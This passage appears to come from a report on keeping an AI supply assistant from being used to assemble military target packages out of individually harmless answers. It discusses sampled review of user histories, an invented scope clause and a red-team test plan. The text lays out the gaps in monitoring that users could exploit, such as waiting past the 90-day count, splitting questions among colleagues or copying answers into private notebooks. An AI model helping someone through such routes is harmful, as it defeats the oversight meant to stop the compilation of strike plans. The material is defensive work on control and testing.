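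Existing rules for data transfers offer a model. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) calls for logs of all data imports and exports. At least part of these logs should be checked every month, and all of them for SECRET and TOP SECRET systems. According to the 2025 edition of *Guidelines for data transfers*, these checks help to identify both people who abuse their transfer privileges and unusual patterns that may indicate an attempt to remove data secretly.

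A reviewer who checks only a sample of histories can take a long time to find one person. Suppose the reviewer reads 10 of the 200 officers' histories each week, chosen at random, and recognises aggregation in 80% of the histories that contain it. An officer who is collecting pieces then has a 4% chance of being caught each week. The cumulative chance is 15% after four weeks and reaches 50% only after 17. Reading 40 histories a week would raise it to 50% in four weeks, but if each history takes 15 minutes, the work would grow from 2.5 hours a week to 10.

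Random samples include histories that the monitor didn't flag, so the organisation can also use them to estimate how common aggregation is overall, which it can't do from flagged histories alone. If a reviewer reads 300 randomly chosen histories and finds no aggregation, the organisation can be 95% confident that it is present in no more than about 1.2% of histories, allowing for the 20% of cases the reviewer would miss.

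### Once answers leave the system

Foley recognised that a person could read a secret and retype it to send to someone else, or pass it on by telephone, and he treated this as a flow outside the system. An organisation worried about this can assume that anything a person has read may flow into anything they write, but then their ordinary emails would inherit the label of every restricted file they had opened.

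*Agent libOS* doesn't control a recipient after delivery either. The controls differ in how much protection remains after a user copies answers into a private notebook:

| Control | What remains after copying |
|---|---|
| Source labels | The log of what the user received. Retyped text has no label. |
| Product check | Nothing, unless the product has to pass through a gate later, for example to enter a command system. |
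| Approved task | The limit on which answers the user could obtain in the first place. |
| Less detail | The missing detail is missing from the notebook too. |
| Later review | Evidence that the user collected the pieces, but not of what the user made from them. |

An outsider who writes weapon software with a public assistant and runs it on their own hardware never has to pass the supplier's check at the point where the pieces are put together. The supplier then has to rely mainly on withholding some answers and on what it can find in the user's conversation history.

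### A scope clause that covers sets of answers

A rule that lists forbidden requests gives none of these controls a combined product to look for. The following invented clause for the supply assistant covers both single answers and sets:

Under a rule on combined answers, the assistant may help to move, store and supply friendly forces, but nobody may use it to produce a target package or strike plan, whether through one answer or several. Answers form a set if they concern the same place, unit or vessel and, within 90 days, went to the same person, to people assigned to the same task, or into the same document. A set is restricted if an experienced targeting officer could learn from it both a time and a weakness for that place, unit or vessel, and no single answer gives both. Staff may hold a restricted set only for a movement order that someone else has approved, and the set may leave the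 order's file only after the release officer has approved the exact version and its destination. If the assistant cannot tell whether an answer would complete a restricted set, it gives the answer without exact times and refers the question to the release officer, who replies within one hour.

Paragraph 1 has no time limit, so a user who waits 91 days between questions still breaks the rule, although the automatic count in paragraph 2 won't catch the violation. The reference to documents covers staff who each contribute one harmless paragraph to a document. Paragraph 3 adapts the tests for a classified compilation, and a targeting officer can judge whether a set meets the adapted tests.

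Under paragraph 4, a supply officer with an order for the port can still get all four answers. The restriction applies when the answers leave the order's file. The release officer can then check the source record and any earlier releases. Paragraph 5 avoids refusing every doubtful question, but it works only if the release officer is available at night. A clause for a coding assistant would need a different paragraph 3, based on what the assembled program can do in a test.

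### Testing the clause

The organisation should test the clause on invented ports and units, so that the exercise doesn't produce a real target package. A test could proceed as follows:

1. Targeting officers write 60 completion sets from kinds of answer that the assistant gives. A second officer confirms that each set is enough for the product and that removing any answer makes it insufficient.
2. Supply officers prepare 2,000 legitimate requests for the same kinds of answer, based on past movement orders.
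3. Testers try to collect the 60 sets, 15 in each of four ways: in one session, over 60 simulated days, through three colleagues who share a document, and by copying answers into a notebook outside the system.
4. The organisation repeats the test with no controls, with each control alone and with all of them together.
5. Officers who don't know which controls were active judge whether each resulting product is complete.

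The main result is the share of attempts that end in a complete product. The organisation should count the products that testers complete separately from those they export through a gate. If testers complete 20 of the 60 products and export 3, the product check may be working well, but the testers have still read 20 prohibited files.

The false-block rate is the share of the 2,000 legitimate requests that the controls refuse. The organisation should also record answers too vague for an officer to finish a task, and replies that take longer than the promised hour. It should report all three measures by job, because the controls could refuse most of one small group's legitimate requests even if the overall rate is only 2%.

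Time to detection runs from when the tester receives the last piece to the first alert that a person acts on. An alert before the last piece counts as early detection. The organisation also needs to report undetected attempts. If it detects only 10 of 60 attempts, each in under a day, the median time to detection for those 10 is under a day, even though it missed 83% of all attempts.

Sixty attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. If none succeeds, the organisation can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 4.9%, provided the attempts are independent and typical of what real users would try. If none of the 15 attempts through colleagues succeeds, the corresponding limit for those attempts is about 18%.
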